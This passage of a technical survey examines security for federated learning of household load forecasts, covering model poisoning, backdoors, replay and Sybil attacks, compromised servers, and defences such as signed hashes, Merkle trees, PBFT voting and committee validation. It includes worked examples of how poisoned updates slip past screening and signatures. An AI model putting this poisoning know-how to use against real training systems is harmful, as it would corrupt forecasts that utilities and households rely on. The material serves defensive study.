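Suppose one of ten clients is an attacker and $d = 0.02$. If honest training corrects the whole error each round, the weight stays at 0.502. If it corrects a tenth, the weight drifts to 0.52, and if it corrects a hundredth, to 0.70. With three attackers and a correction of a tenth, the weight would drift to 0.56. In every round the attacker's value is only 0.02 above the honest ones, so a check that compares clients with one another finds little. A comparison with readings the server trusts could reveal the drift.

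An attacker has many more ways to damage a model with thousands of weights without standing out. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that malicious updates can degrade the global model even when their values, directions or distances from honest updates are plausible.

Picking different clients at random each round is another possible protection. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2024), which proposes a design without a central server, counts this as an advantage because a malicious client then cannot attack in every round. The benefit is limited because each chosen client has more influence on the average. If a system picks 10 clients out of 100, a lone attacker takes part in a tenth of the rounds, but supplies a tenth of the average instead of a hundredth. These two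 effects cancel out if the attacker is shifting the model slowly over many rounds. An attacker who needs only one large update has an 88% chance of being chosen at least once in 20 rounds.

### Tests on load forecasts

Qureshi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Performance Impact of Poisoning Attacks on Load Forecasting*, ran two poisoning attacks on a federated load forecaster when most such research dealt with classification tasks such as image recognition. They followed this in 2022 with a fuller demonstration, in which compromised clients sent poisoned weights for an LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences. They also proposed detecting the attack by grouping similar updates, according to Agah and colleagues, who conclude from this work that federated learning dilutes the influence of any one bad client but also gives attackers more places to get in.

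Bad updates can come from faulty clients as well as malicious ones. *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (2022) develops a framework for federated load forecasting that is meant to withstand both.

*Rethinking Federated Learning* (Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Glasgow, measured how much damage one malicious client in ten can do. The study divided a public record of hourly load among ten clients. The load ranged from 7,263 to 21,349 MW, the demand of a whole region, which is much smoother than a household's. The forecaster was a small network with layers of 100, 50 and 1 units. After 100 rounds, with two local epochs (passes through the client's own data) per round, its average MAPE was 1.4%.

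One client then reversed the signs of some of its weights before sending them, and the average MAPE rose to 92.2%. Reversing a weight's sign does not change its magnitude, so a cap on magnitude would not catch the alteration.

The one-weight example may explain why the damage was so great. If all ten clients arrive at 0.50 but one of them sends $-0.50$ instead, the mean is 0.40, a fifth lower. Averaging cuts the trained weight by the same fraction every round. If local training corrects half of the error each time, the weight settles at about 0.33, and if it corrects only a tenth, at about 0.14. The forecasts shrink towards zero, and a forecast of zero has a MAPE of 100%, so an error of 92% probably means that the attacked model predicted almost no load.

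Manzoor and colleagues then varied how they divided training between local epochs and global rounds, keeping the total at about 1,000 epochs per client and continuing the attack throughout.

| Local epochs per round | Global rounds | Average MAPE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 500 | 68.1% |
| 3 | 333 | 45.4% |
| 5 | 200 | 22.5% |
| 7 | 143 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.3% |

They attribute the improvement to fewer rounds, which give the attacker fewer opportunities, and to longer local training, which overwrites more of the damage before the next average. Their results support the second reason better. With two local epochs per round, the MAPE under attack was 92.2% after 100 rounds but 68.1% after 500, even though the longer run gave the attacker five times as many opportunities. If fewer attacks were the main protection, the error should have been larger after 500 rounds.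 The difference could also reflect large variation between runs, in which case the exact figures in the table deserve less weight.

The schedule requires no extra computation and cuts the data each device exchanges with the server from 76,000 to 7,600 kilobytes. It limits the damage from an attack but does not identify the attacker. The 4.3% error is still three times the error without an attack, though some of the difference may come from the schedule itself, because the study doesn't report an attack-free result for each schedule. All ten clients also drew on the same regional load. Households have more varied habits, and long local training on different data makes their models diverge, which could reduce the accuracy gain expected from federated learning.

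An attacker may also slow training without making the forecasts worse. Manzoor's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Securing Intelligent Networks*, describes an attack called Fed-CRA that does this by making training take more rounds. *Novel Stealth Communication Round Attack and Robust Incentivized Federated Averaging* points out that the delay can hold up decisions that depend on the forecast. An operator who monitors only RMSE or MAPE would not notice this attack, so the number and duration of training rounds are worth recording too.

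### Altered messages, old messages and replaced models

An outsider on the network can change the tenth client's 0.50 to 5.50. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, attribute this kind of change to a "middleman" between client and server. The attacker may be able to reach many clients at once, for instance through a shared mobile network like the one in the second Polish attack. Someone who can alter all ten messages doesn't need an extreme value, because adding 0.50 to each moves the mean to 1.00 and keeps the values consistent with one another. Screening can also make matters worse if the server excludes clients whose updates look wrong, because an outsider can then get an honest household excluded by altering its messages.

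In a *replay attack*, the outsider records a genuine update and resends it later. Suppose a client reported 0.20 in an early round, before the model had learned much. Replacing that client's current 0.50 with the old value lowers the mean to 0.47. If clients send changes instead of complete weights, resending an early change of $+0.30$ pushes a finished model from 0.50 to 0.53. A winter update resent in summer could also distort the forecast. The attacker can only resend messages from honest clients, which keeps the damage modest. However, hashes and signatures alone don't detect the attack, because the client really did create the message.

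Replaying an old model to the clients can do more harm than replaying a client's old update to the server. After an operator finds a backdoor and retrains the model, the old version is still in circulation with a valid signature. An outsider who resends it to the clients brings the backdoor back.

An outsider who replaces the global model gets the full effect at once, because no updates from honest clients dilute it. If the false weight is 1.00, every client that receives it starts from 1.00. During training, the damage may be temporary. If the correct weight is 0.50 and local training removes 90% of the error, clients would return 0.55 in that round and less in later ones. After the last round, no further training corrects the model unless clients personalise it on their own readings. The finished model therefore needs at least as much protection as the updates.

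### One attacker with many identities

In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker poses as many participants. Each false client can have its own valid key and send correctly signed updates.

An attacker who creates false identities can shift the average without sending conspicuous values. Suppose ten honest clients average 0.50 and the attacker wants a mean of 1.00. With one false client, the attacker has to send 6.00. With ten, each sends 1.50, and with 90, each sends about 1.06. In the last case, the honest values of around 0.50 are the outliers, and a screening rule that trusts the majority would remove them. False identities can also swing any vote in which each identity counts once.

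How easily an attacker can add false clients depends on enrolment. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe federated learning as designed for thousands or millions of users without restrictions on eligibility, such as people with smartphones. An electricity company already knows its connection points, so it could issue one identity per meter. An attacker would then need 90 meters or 90 stolen keys to create 90 false clients. A company that sells energy-management devices to anybody and accepts each new device as a client would not have that protection.

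### What a compromised server can do

A malicious client can influence the model only through its own update, as *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) points out. A compromised server controls how all the updates are combined. According to *PRoVeFL* (2026), it can give some clients too much weight, leave out honest clients' updates, or alter updates before combining them.

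A server that leaves out some updates changes the model little when the clients are alike. In the ten-client example, keeping only the three highest honest values would give a mean of 0.513. Real households vary more, so a server could keep only the updates from homes with solar panels and produce a model that underestimates midday demand in homes without them, even though every update it used was genuine, unaltered and correctly signed.

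Altering the result is simpler still. Whoever controls the server can report 1.00 whatever the clients sent, so nobody has to submit a suspicious 5.50. They can also send the correct model to some clients and a false one to others, which no ordinary client can do. Screening on the same server offers no protection, because they can switch it off or change the average afterwards.

Early defences did not address an unreliable server. Blanchard and colleagues assumed the server was reliable, but noted that established methods of running the same process on several machines could remove the dependence on a single server. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) observed in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* that existing methods for tolerating dishonest participants all required a trusted central server.

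A compromised server can sign a false global model, so the server's signature doesn't show that the model is correct. Clients can compare hashes of the models they received to detect whether the server sent them different versions, but the hashes will match if it sent everyone the same false average. To detect that error, another party would have to recompute the average from the updates the clients signed.

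## Checking with hashes and signatures that nothing was altered

To check whether an update changed in transit, the server needs something to compare it with. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which the server can use instead of a full second copy. Anyone can compute the hash, because the calculation uses no secret.

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the hash of "1" begins with 6b86b273 and the hash of "2" with d4735e3a. Nobody can tell from two different hashes whether the files differ by one digit or completely.

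### Three properties of SHA-256

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the calculation in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), and a 2015 edition left the technical content unchanged. NIST's reference page *Hash Functions* lists three things that should be infeasible for an attacker, meaning they would take an unrealistic amount of computing. Making each one infeasible prevents a different attack on a federated update.

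| Property | What should be infeasible | Attack this prevents | Strength of SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | Finding an input that produces a given hash | Someone reconstructs an update from its hash | 256 bits |
| Second-preimage resistance | Finding a second input with the same hash as a given one | An outsider swaps an honest update for a false one with the same hash | 240 bits for a 4 MB file |
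| Collision resistance | Finding any two inputs with the same hash | A client prepares a harmless and a harmful update with the same hash, and later swaps them | 128 bits |

A strength of $n$ bits means an attack takes about $2^n$ attempts. Yaga and colleagues calculate that the entire Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, would need about 36 trillion years to find one SHA-256 collision.

Finding two files with the same hash, called a collision, is easier than finding a file that matches a given hash, because the attacker can choose both files. The older hash function SHA-1 failed because of collisions. NIST puts its collision resistance below 80 bits and has disallowed it for digital signatures since the end of 2013. NIST plans to phase SHA-1 out of its last remaining protocols by the end of 2030. A forecasting system that still relies on SHA-1 should replace it, especially if the system's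 own clients may be dishonest.

### From weights to a signed record

A digital signature shows who made a hash, which the hash can't show by itself. The client holds a secret key, and the server has the matching public key from enrolment. Only the secret key can produce a signature that passes a check with the public key. The client signs the 32-byte hash, which is quicker than signing the whole update.

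The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The client converts its weights to bytes in a format that all participants have agreed on.
2. It adds its identity, the round number and a *nonce*, a number it uses only once, and hashes everything together.
3. It signs the hash with its secret key.
4. It records the hash and the signature somewhere that others can read them, such as a ledger. How several computers decide what enters a ledger is a separate problem.
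5. It sends the update to the server.
6. The server hashes what it received and compares the result with the recorded hash.
7. The server checks the signature, and also that the client is enrolled, the round is the current one and the nonce is new. The update enters the average only if it passes every check.

If $m$ stands for the bytes of the weights, $k$ for the client's identity, $t$ for the round, $\nu$ for the nonce and $\|$ for joining end to end, steps 2 and 3 are

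$$h = H(m \,\|\, k \,\|\, t \,\|\, \nu), \qquad s = \text{Sign}_{\text{secret key}}(h)$$

Das, Banerjee and Mohanty (2026), in *iGRAIL*, describe a procedure of this kind for hospitals that train a shared model on patient records. Their system encrypts the update first and hashes the encrypted file. The hash goes on a blockchain, while the model itself stays elsewhere. The system decides whether to admit an update by multiplying four factors:

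$$v = a \cdot I \cdot S \cdot F$$

Each factor is 1 if its check succeeds and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the product zero. The checks are that the client is authorised ($a$), the hashes match ($I$), the signature is valid ($S$) and the update is fresh ($F$), meaning its round is current and its nonce is unused. In a test of four cases, the system accepted a valid update and rejected a tampered one, a replayed one and one from an unauthorised client.

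The checks take very little computing time. Das and colleagues found that a 4 MB file took an average of 2.4 milliseconds to protect and 2.5 to verify. In a 20-round run with three clients, verification took 0.045 seconds out of 37. They did not measure the delays that a live blockchain would add while confirming entries.

### What goes wrong when a step is missing

**No agreed byte format.** The same weight can have many different representations in a computer. The table shows four for the honest client's 0.50.

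| Format | Bytes, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|
| Text, "0.50" | 30 2E 35 30 |
| 32-bit number, most significant byte first | 3F 00 00 00 |
| 32-bit number, least significant byte first | 00 00 00 3F |
| 64-bit number, most significant byte first | 3F E0 00 00 00 00 00 00 |

The same model weights can be stored as different bytes, and each version would give a different hash. If a client hashes 64-bit numbers and the server converts the weights to 32 bits before checking, an honest update fails the check in every round. Listing the model's layers in a different order has the same effect. The safest approach is for the server to hash the bytes as they arrived, before any program loads them as numbers.

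Rounding causes similar false alarms when several computers recompute the average and compare hashes. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. Two honest computers that add the updates in different orders can therefore get different hashes. They need to agree on the order, or convert the weights to whole numbers before adding.

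The format also has to show where each field ends. If a program simply joins the digits, client 1 in round 12 and client 11 in round 2 both become "112". Giving each field a fixed length removes the ambiguity.

If a file travels with an unsigned hash, an outsider who changes 0.50 to 5.50 can replace the hash with that of the false update, and the comparison succeeds. With a signature, the outsider would also need the client's secret key. The server must have the right public key, because an attacker who registers a key under the client's name at enrolment can make signatures that pass.

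Each message needs a round number and a nonce. A replayed message has a correct hash and a genuine signature, so the server can tell that it is out of date only from the round number. The client must sign the round number too, or an outsider could change it. The nonce prevents the server from counting the same message twice in one round.

If the server weights each client's model by how many readings it was trained on, the reading count needs the same protection as the model weights. An outsider who multiplied one honest client's count by a million would make the average almost equal to that client's model without changing any model weights. iGRAIL's hash formula omits the count, although the paper's averaging formula uses it.

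A signed message is enough to detect tampering in transit, without a separate record. A record outside the server's control is useful in later disputes because it prevents a client from substituting a different update afterwards and makes it harder for the server to deny that the client submitted one.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A record also needs protection against changes. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the previous one. If $R_i$ is the content of entry $i$, its hash is

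$$H_i = \text{SHA-256}(R_i \,\|\, H_{i-1})$$

In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry means its hash no longer matches the stored copy. In *Trust-by-design monitoring and energy management for renewable microgrids using distributed ledger technology*, Muntean, Tîrnovan and Beleiu built such a chain into a simulated controller for a small solar microgrid. The controller logged solar output, load, battery level and its own decision every 15 minutes, producing 96 entries a day. When they raised the solar reading in entry 11 by 0.5 kW, verification failed.

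This test covers an attacker who edits an entry without updating the hashes. The ledger has only one writer, and the paper describes no signatures, so an intruder who could write to the controller's storage could recompute the hashes of entries 11 to 96 in well under a second and make the chain consistent again. To detect that, someone else would need a copy of a later hash from the original chain, which would no longer match the rewritten one. Signing each entry would also help if the intruder couldn't get the signing key.

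A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes of many updates into one, called the root. With four updates, the calculation is

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34})$$

The server publishes the root. Client 3 can then check that the record includes its update by asking for $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. It hashes its own update to get $h_3$, combines that with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with the root. With 1,000 clients, each client needs at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes, while the full list would take 32,000 bytes.

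If the server leaves client 3's update out of the tree, it cannot supply hashes that lead from that update to the root, which exposes the omission. The server could still record the update and then ignore it when averaging. To detect that, someone must recompute the average.

### Checking the model that comes back

The same method works for models sent from the server to clients. The server records the hash of each new global model with its round number and signs both. Each client hashes the model it downloads, compares the result with the recorded hash and checks the signature. Clients should read the record from a source other than the server. If they all use the same record, the server can't send different models to different clients without detection.

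To prevent an outsider from resending an old model with a backdoor, the client should refuse any version older than the last one it accepted. A device that has been offline since before the operator found the backdoor also needs a trustworthy way to learn the current version number before it accepts a model.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing models that consist of several files. OpenSSF describes it as a list of the files and their hashes, with one signature over the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so the model needs no repackaging. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced software that signs and verifies models of any type or size. OpenSSF quotes Maruseac's advice to sign a model after training it and verify it at every use.

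Checking at every use matters because an attacker can replace the file after the download. Many systems protect downloads with TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, but Sharif notes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that TLS does not protect a model against changes after the connection ends. The client's software must also enforce the check, which the controllers in the Polish attack did not do.

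A matching hash shows only that the client has the model on record. If a compromised server records a false average, every client's check still succeeds.

### The ten-client example, run twice

Nine honest clients report weights that add up to 4.50. In the first run, the tenth client is also honest, but an outsider changes its update from 0.50 to 5.50 in transit. In the second, the tenth client sets its own update to 5.50, then hashes and signs it as usual.

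| | Outsider alters the update | Client crafts the update |
|---|---|---|
| Value the client hashes and signs | 0.50 | 5.50 |
| Value the server receives | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Do the hashes match? | No | Yes |
| Is the signature valid for the received update? | No | Yes |
| Server's decision | Reject | Accept |
| Global weight | 0.50, from the other nine | 1.00 |

The check detects only changes made after the client created the hash. NIST likewise describes the purpose of a hash as detecting whether a message has changed since its hash was generated. A client that honestly trains on poisoned readings and gets 0.625 also passes, because the readings were already false when it created the hash.

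Even in the first run, the outsider achieves something, because the server doesn't get the true value unless the client can resend it.

The signature does not protect the forecast in the second run, but the operator can later use it to show that the 5.50 came from somebody with the tenth client's key, and can exclude that client from further rounds.

Das and colleagues attacked an ordinary federated system and iGRAIL in different ways, so their comparison is no evidence that iGRAIL resists poisoning. From round 6 to round 20, they sent a deliberately distorted update to the ordinary system, and its accuracy fell sharply. For iGRAIL, they used tampered submissions, which failed verification, and its accuracy stayed fairly stable. They acknowledge that a poisoned update from a legitimate client can pass all the cryptographic checks.

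They conclude that a system must compare hashes, check authorisation, origin and freshness, and also check the model's content where the expected attacks require it. Their paper concerns healthcare, but the argument doesn't depend on what the data describe.

*Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry coalition that develops standards for tracing the origin of digital content, is less precise about timing. It suggests using a data set's recorded hash to verify that no data-poisoning attack has modified the data. This check can detect only changes made after the hash was recorded. If a household's readings were already false by then, the hash will match the false data.

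### Signing at the meter

Signing data closer to its source would leave less room for undetected changes. In the designs so far, the client signs after training, so an intruder can edit its stored readings before then. A meter with its own secret key could sign each reading when it is taken, together with the time and a running number. The signature check would then fail if the reading were later changed, and a gap in the numbers would show that a reading was missing. Muntean and colleagues' ledger starts one step after the meter, when the controller logs the values it has received.

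The server can't check the readings, because federated learning doesn't send them to it. An uncompromised energy manager can check them before training, which protects the household if someone tampers with the link from the meter or with the stored data. An intruder who controls the energy manager can skip the check and train on invented readings, or write the weights directly. Either way, the server would still receive a correctly signed update.

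To close that gap, the client would have to prove that it trained on signed readings. Cryptographic proofs can in principle do this without revealing the readings. A simpler option is an occasional audit, in which the household gives its signed readings to an auditor, who repeats the training and compares the result with the recorded update. This gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. The auditor also has to reproduce the training exactly, including its random choices and rounding, or accept small differences that an attacker might exploit.

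Publishing the hashes of individual readings would create a privacy problem too. Suppose a meter reports between 0 and 9.999 kWh in steps of 0.001. Anyone can hash all 10,000 possible values almost instantly and see which one matches. Preimage resistance doesn't prevent this, because it only protects inputs that can't be guessed from a short list. Appending a long secret random number to each reading before hashing solves the problem.

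### Why a signed reading can still be false

A meter can only sign what its sensor measures. Suppose the tenth household uses 2.0 kWh in one hour and 1.0 kWh in the next, but 0.4 kWh of the second hour's use goes to a heater that somebody has wired around the meter. The meter then signs readings of 2.0 and 0.6 kWh. Training on that pattern gives a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.50. The average weight across the ten clients falls to 0.48, so an honest household that has just used 2.0 kWh gets a forecast of 0.96 kWh, which is 4% too low. All the signatures are still valid, because nobody altered the readings after the meter took them.

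A faulty sensor can have the same effect, depending on the fault. One that always reads 20% low does no harm in this small model, because it lowers both hours' readings by the same proportion and the ratio stays at 0.50. A sensor that fails only when it is hot would distort the ratio. An installer who fits a current sensor backwards can make a home's solar exports look like consumption, which would make a net-load forecast badly wrong. Checking the meter's signatures would not reveal such faults, but comparing the meter with a second instrument might.

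An attacker who has the meter's secret key doesn't need to interfere with the sensor or the wiring. Designers of energy ledgers plan for stolen keys. For example, *Blockchain Multi-Body Balanced Consensus Approach Adapted to Electricity Business Characteristics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes attackers who use a stolen key to forge transactions. Yaga and colleagues note that the thieves in reported cryptocurrency thefts almost certainly obtained private keys rather than breaking into the blockchain itself. Special hardware can make a key very hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the meter's software may still be able to send false readings to that hardware and get valid signatures for them.

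## Reaching agreement on which updates count

A record of hashes protects clients only if nobody can rewrite it or show different versions to different people. A company that keeps the record alone can do both. The grid operator, several retailers and the regulator could each keep a copy instead, but they would then need a way to keep the copies identical.

Signatures alone don't ensure that the record-keepers agree on which updates count. Suppose the tenth client signs two updates for the same round, 0.50 and 5.50, and sends one to half of the record-keepers and the other to the rest. Every signature is valid and every hash matches, yet half of the copies give a global weight of 0.50 and the other half give 1.00. The record-keepers, or validators, therefore have to reach consensus on one version even though some of them may lie.

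### A vote among ten validators

The classic method is Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT. Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, describe a version for federated learning. With ten validators, recording one training round takes four steps:

1. One validator, the leader, proposes an entry that contains the hashes of the updates and the new average. It signs the entry and sends it to the others.
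2. Each validator checks the signatures and repeats the calculation. If everything is correct, it sends all the others a signed "prepare" message that names the entry.
3. A validator that holds seven matching prepare messages sends a "commit" message.
4. A validator that holds seven matching commit messages adds the entry to its copy and treats it as final.

If the leader stays silent or the vote fails, another validator takes over as leader.

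The number seven comes from the fault bound. To tolerate $f$ faulty validators, the system needs

$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

validators in total and $2f+1$ matching messages at each stage. Ten validators therefore tolerate three liars.

Suppose the leader and two accomplices lie. They propose entry A to some validators and entry B to others, and they vote for both. Each of the seven honest validators votes for only one entry. With three false votes, each entry needs four honest votes to reach the required seven. Passing both would take eight honest validators, so at most one entry can pass. With four liars, the six honest validators could split evenly, giving each entry seven votes. Three honest copies would then show A and three would show B.

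In general, the system has to keep working when $f$ validators don't vote, so it can't wait for more than $n-f$ votes. Any two groups of $n-f$ validators share at least $n-2f$ members. At least one of those shared members must be honest, so $n-2f$ has to be larger than $f$, which gives the bound $n > 3f$.

Four faulty validators out of ten can also stop new entries to the record by staying silent, because the other six cannot reach the required seven votes. Seven faulty validators have enough votes to add any entry they like.

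The bound applies to validators, regardless of how many clients send bad updates. Most designs use few validators because each one has to message all the others. Ten validators exchange 180 prepare and commit messages per entry, whereas a thousand households acting as validators would exchange about two million.

### Proof of work, proof of stake and permissioned voting

PBFT needs a fixed list of voters. Open networks such as Bitcoin have no such list, so they guard against Sybil attacks by tying influence to something expensive. In *proof of work*, computers compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the first to solve it writes the next entry. In *proof of stake*, a participant's chance of writing the next entry depends on how much money they have deposited.

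| | Proof of work | Proof of stake | Permissioned voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone with computing power | Anyone who makes a deposit | Organisations on an agreed list |
| What has to be true | Honest participants have most of the computing power | Honest participants hold most of the deposits, or two-thirds in some designs | Fewer than a third of the validators are faulty |
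| When an entry is final | Never with certainty, but a reversal becomes less likely with each later entry | The same in older designs; some newer ones add a vote that makes entries final | As soon as the vote ends |
| Typical delay | About an hour on Bitcoin, if users wait for the customary six entries | Seconds to minutes | Seconds or less with few validators |
| Energy use | Very high | Low | Low |

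The delay slows training but not forecasting, because each client runs the finished model on its own device. If a system trains for 100 rounds and waits an hour after each, the waiting adds more than four days. With a two-second vote, it adds less than four minutes. A utility that retrains its model every few months could accept the longer delay, but nightly retraining would be impossible.

Permissioned voting also suits most electricity forecasting better because a utility knows its customers and business partners. It can draw up a list of validators and doesn't need a computationally intensive puzzle to keep out false identities. Proof of stake can give the most influence to participants with large deposits and poor data (Rangwala et al.), a drawback specific to machine learning.

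### Genuine updates and good updates

Suppose the tenth client sends everyone the same correctly signed value of 5.50. Ten honest validators find it unaltered, vote unanimously to record it and agree on an average of 1.00. The vote prevents a dishonest server from reporting a different average, but the global weight is still twice what it should be.

Honest validators can all work out whether an update arrived unaltered, but they may disagree about whether it is any good if they test it on different data. The fault bound doesn't account for this disagreement. Suppose a household with solar panels sends an honest but unusual update, and five of the seven honest validators find that it improves the forecast. If the other two and the three dishonest validators vote against it, the update gets five votes out of ten and fails, even though most honest validators supported it.

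One solution is for validators to vote on the scores rather than the verdict. Each validator publishes a signed score, the validators agree on the list of scores through a PBFT vote, and everyone applies the same rule to that list. If the rule is to take the median of ten scores, three dishonest validators cannot push the result outside the range of the honest scores. They can still move it within that range, which matters when honest scores vary widely.

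### How validators judge quality

In *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a small committee of clients sits out each training round and tests the other clients' updates on its own data. An update's score is the median of the accuracies members report. Only updates with high enough scores enter the ledger, and the clients who sent the best ones can form the next committee.

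Li and colleagues tested this with 900 simulated devices that classified handwritten characters. Attackers added random noise to their updates, and attackers on the committee gave one another's updates scores of 90% to 100%. The system withstood a much larger share of attackers than plain averaging did.

*A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee* (2021) adds a check on the leader. All committee members share their scores, and each uses them to draw up a list of updates to accept. A randomly chosen leader proposes its own list, which the others compare with theirs. If the members don't agree, the procedure restarts with another randomly chosen leader.

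Other designs do not rely on each member's own test data. In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), the clients first agree on a single "judge model", which then checks the updates for signs of poisoning. In *TITAN-FedAnil+* (2026), a group of reputable companies compares the updates with one another and excludes statistical outliers from the ledger entry.

*Proof of federated learning* replaces the puzzle in proof of work with useful training. The network divides its clients into pools, each run by a miner, a computer that competes to write the next entry. Every pool trains its own federated model. The model with the highest accuracy on an agreed test set becomes the global model after the other miners check its claimed accuracy.

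This method needs at least one pool without an attacker. *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version without this requirement. It keeps the competition between pools, but each miner replaces averaging with Krum, a rule that selects the one update closest to its neighbours.

### Proof-of-Data

*Proof-of-Data* (Liu, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) divides the work between a large group that trains and a small group that votes. Suppose there are four clients and the system requires three updates. A finishes first and sends out its update. B adds its own and passes on the combined result, and C does the same. The voters then lock the result with a PBFT vote. D was too slow and has to wait for the next vote. A client therefore can't hold up the others by withholding its update.

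The voters also check what clients claim about their data. Each client sends a statistical summary, then splits sampled values into two random-looking parts and sends one part to each of two separate computers. Together, the computers can compare averages with the summary without either seeing the values. This can expose a client that claims to have data it doesn't have. It would not expose a household with a tampered meter, because the summary would match the false readings. A client could also submit an accurate summary and then write 5.50 as its weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does not consider the quality of updates.

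In an image classification test with 4,000 clients and ten voters, of whom at most three were faulty, the protocol reached 92.02% accuracy when the clients had similar amounts of data and none were malicious. A central server reached 92.03%. When the amounts of data were extremely uneven, the protocol's accuracy fell to 87.01%, while the central server still reached 92.02%. The clients with the most data took longest to train and missed the vote. In an energy system, those might be the substations that collect readings from hundreds of homes.

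In further runs, a quarter or a half of the clients were malicious. Accuracy dropped noticeably in some of these runs and hardly at all in others. Liu and colleagues don't describe any specific false updates from these clients. They attribute the losses to the absence of the malicious clients' data and to honest clients who missed the vote, so the test is weak evidence about poisoning. The absolute accuracy figures may also be unreliable, because 92% on 1,000 image categories is far more than a network with two convolutional layers normally achieves.

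### Does proof of work protect a model from poisoning?

Proof of work and proof of stake decide who writes the next entry, but neither method examines the weights. A miner who has solved the puzzle can record an average that includes 5.50 as easily as one that doesn't. There is therefore little reason to expect these methods to protect the global model from poisoning, although *DAG-Based Blockchain Sharding for Secure Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Lee and Kim, 2022) states that they can do so efficiently.

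García-Márquez and colleagues tested the claim directly on three sets of images, using 200 clients in three pools for two of the sets and 100 clients in two pools for the third. An attacker tried to plant a backdoor that made the model assign any image with a small added pattern to a chosen category. One scenario had a single attacker per round, and the other had one in every pool. If all clients took part in every round, attackers made up at most 1% of them in the first scenario and 2% in the second.

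The table shows the backdoor's success rate at the end of training, as a range over the three image sets. There were ten categories, so a rate of about 10% means the attack failed.

| System | One attacker | One attacker in every pool |
|---|---|---|
| Central server, plain averaging | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Proof of work or proof of stake, plain averaging | 97–100% | 99–100% |
| Proof of federated learning | 8–12% | 82–100% |
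| Krum Federated Chain | 8–10% | 8–10% |
| Central server with Krum, no ledger | 9–10% | 7–10% |

The ranges for proof of federated learning cover two slightly different sets of figures that the paper gives for the same tests.

Proof of work and proof of stake gave no protection. In a separate test, a single attacker who mislabelled training images cut digit recognition accuracy under these methods to 10%, no better than guessing. With proof of federated learning, accuracy stayed at 99%.

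Krum suppressed the backdoor about equally well with and without a ledger, so the protection in Krum Federated Chain comes from the screening rule. Competition between pools added a little accuracy on ordinary images, at most about two percentage points when every pool had an attacker. A ledger may still be useful against a dishonest server, which these experiments did not include.

Lee and Kim's own system also depends on added checks. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain, and they tested it with 50 clients that classified handwritten digits. Each client had examples of only two digits, and half of the clients added random noise to their updates. Before building on another client's model, each client looked at three things:

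- the model's accuracy on the client's own test data
- its similarity to the client's own model
- whether one participant had contributed to it too often

Committees then voted on which models entered the global model. The blockchain was the same in every test. Training failed without the similarity check. The model reached 77% with the accuracy and similarity checks together, and 85% when the third check was added. Without the committee vote, poisoned models entered the global model and seriously disrupted training.

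The claim is true in the narrower sense that rewriting a model already in the ledger would take a great deal of computation under proof of work. This protects every recorded model from later tampering, including any that were poisoned before they were recorded.

### When the validators are the weak point

**Colluding validators.** An attacker who controls enough validators can approve poisoned updates or vote against honest ones (*bad-mouthing*). Li and colleagues argue that malicious clients can't get onto a later committee if the first one has an honest majority, because honest members would reject their updates. Attackers can get around this by behaving well until they hold enough seats. Li and colleagues calculate that, in a network of 1,000 clients, this has a noticeable chance of success only if more than half are malicious.

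That is true only of large committees. Suppose 30% of clients are waiting attackers and each round's committee is in effect a random draw. A committee of ten then has about a 5% chance of containing six or more attackers. Over 20 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 62%. With a committee of 100, the chance of an attacker majority in any one round is below one in 10,000.

**False or identical validators.** The fault bound assumes that each validator is a separate participant, so it fails if one attacker can gain many votes by posing as many validators (a Sybil attack). It can also fail when validators have separate owners but run the same software with the same default password, because one intruder can then compromise all of them, much as happened at the Polish wind and solar farms.

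Validators may approve a bad model if their test data is unrepresentative. In Lee and Kim's example with handwritten digits, validators who have only images of 2 and 3 would choose a poisoned model that gets 90% of those right over a clean one that gets 85%, even if the poisoned model fails on every other digit. Validators without solar panels could approve a net-load model that is useless for homes that have them. A backdoor that acts only between 10:30 and 12:30 could pass a test based on the average error for the whole day.

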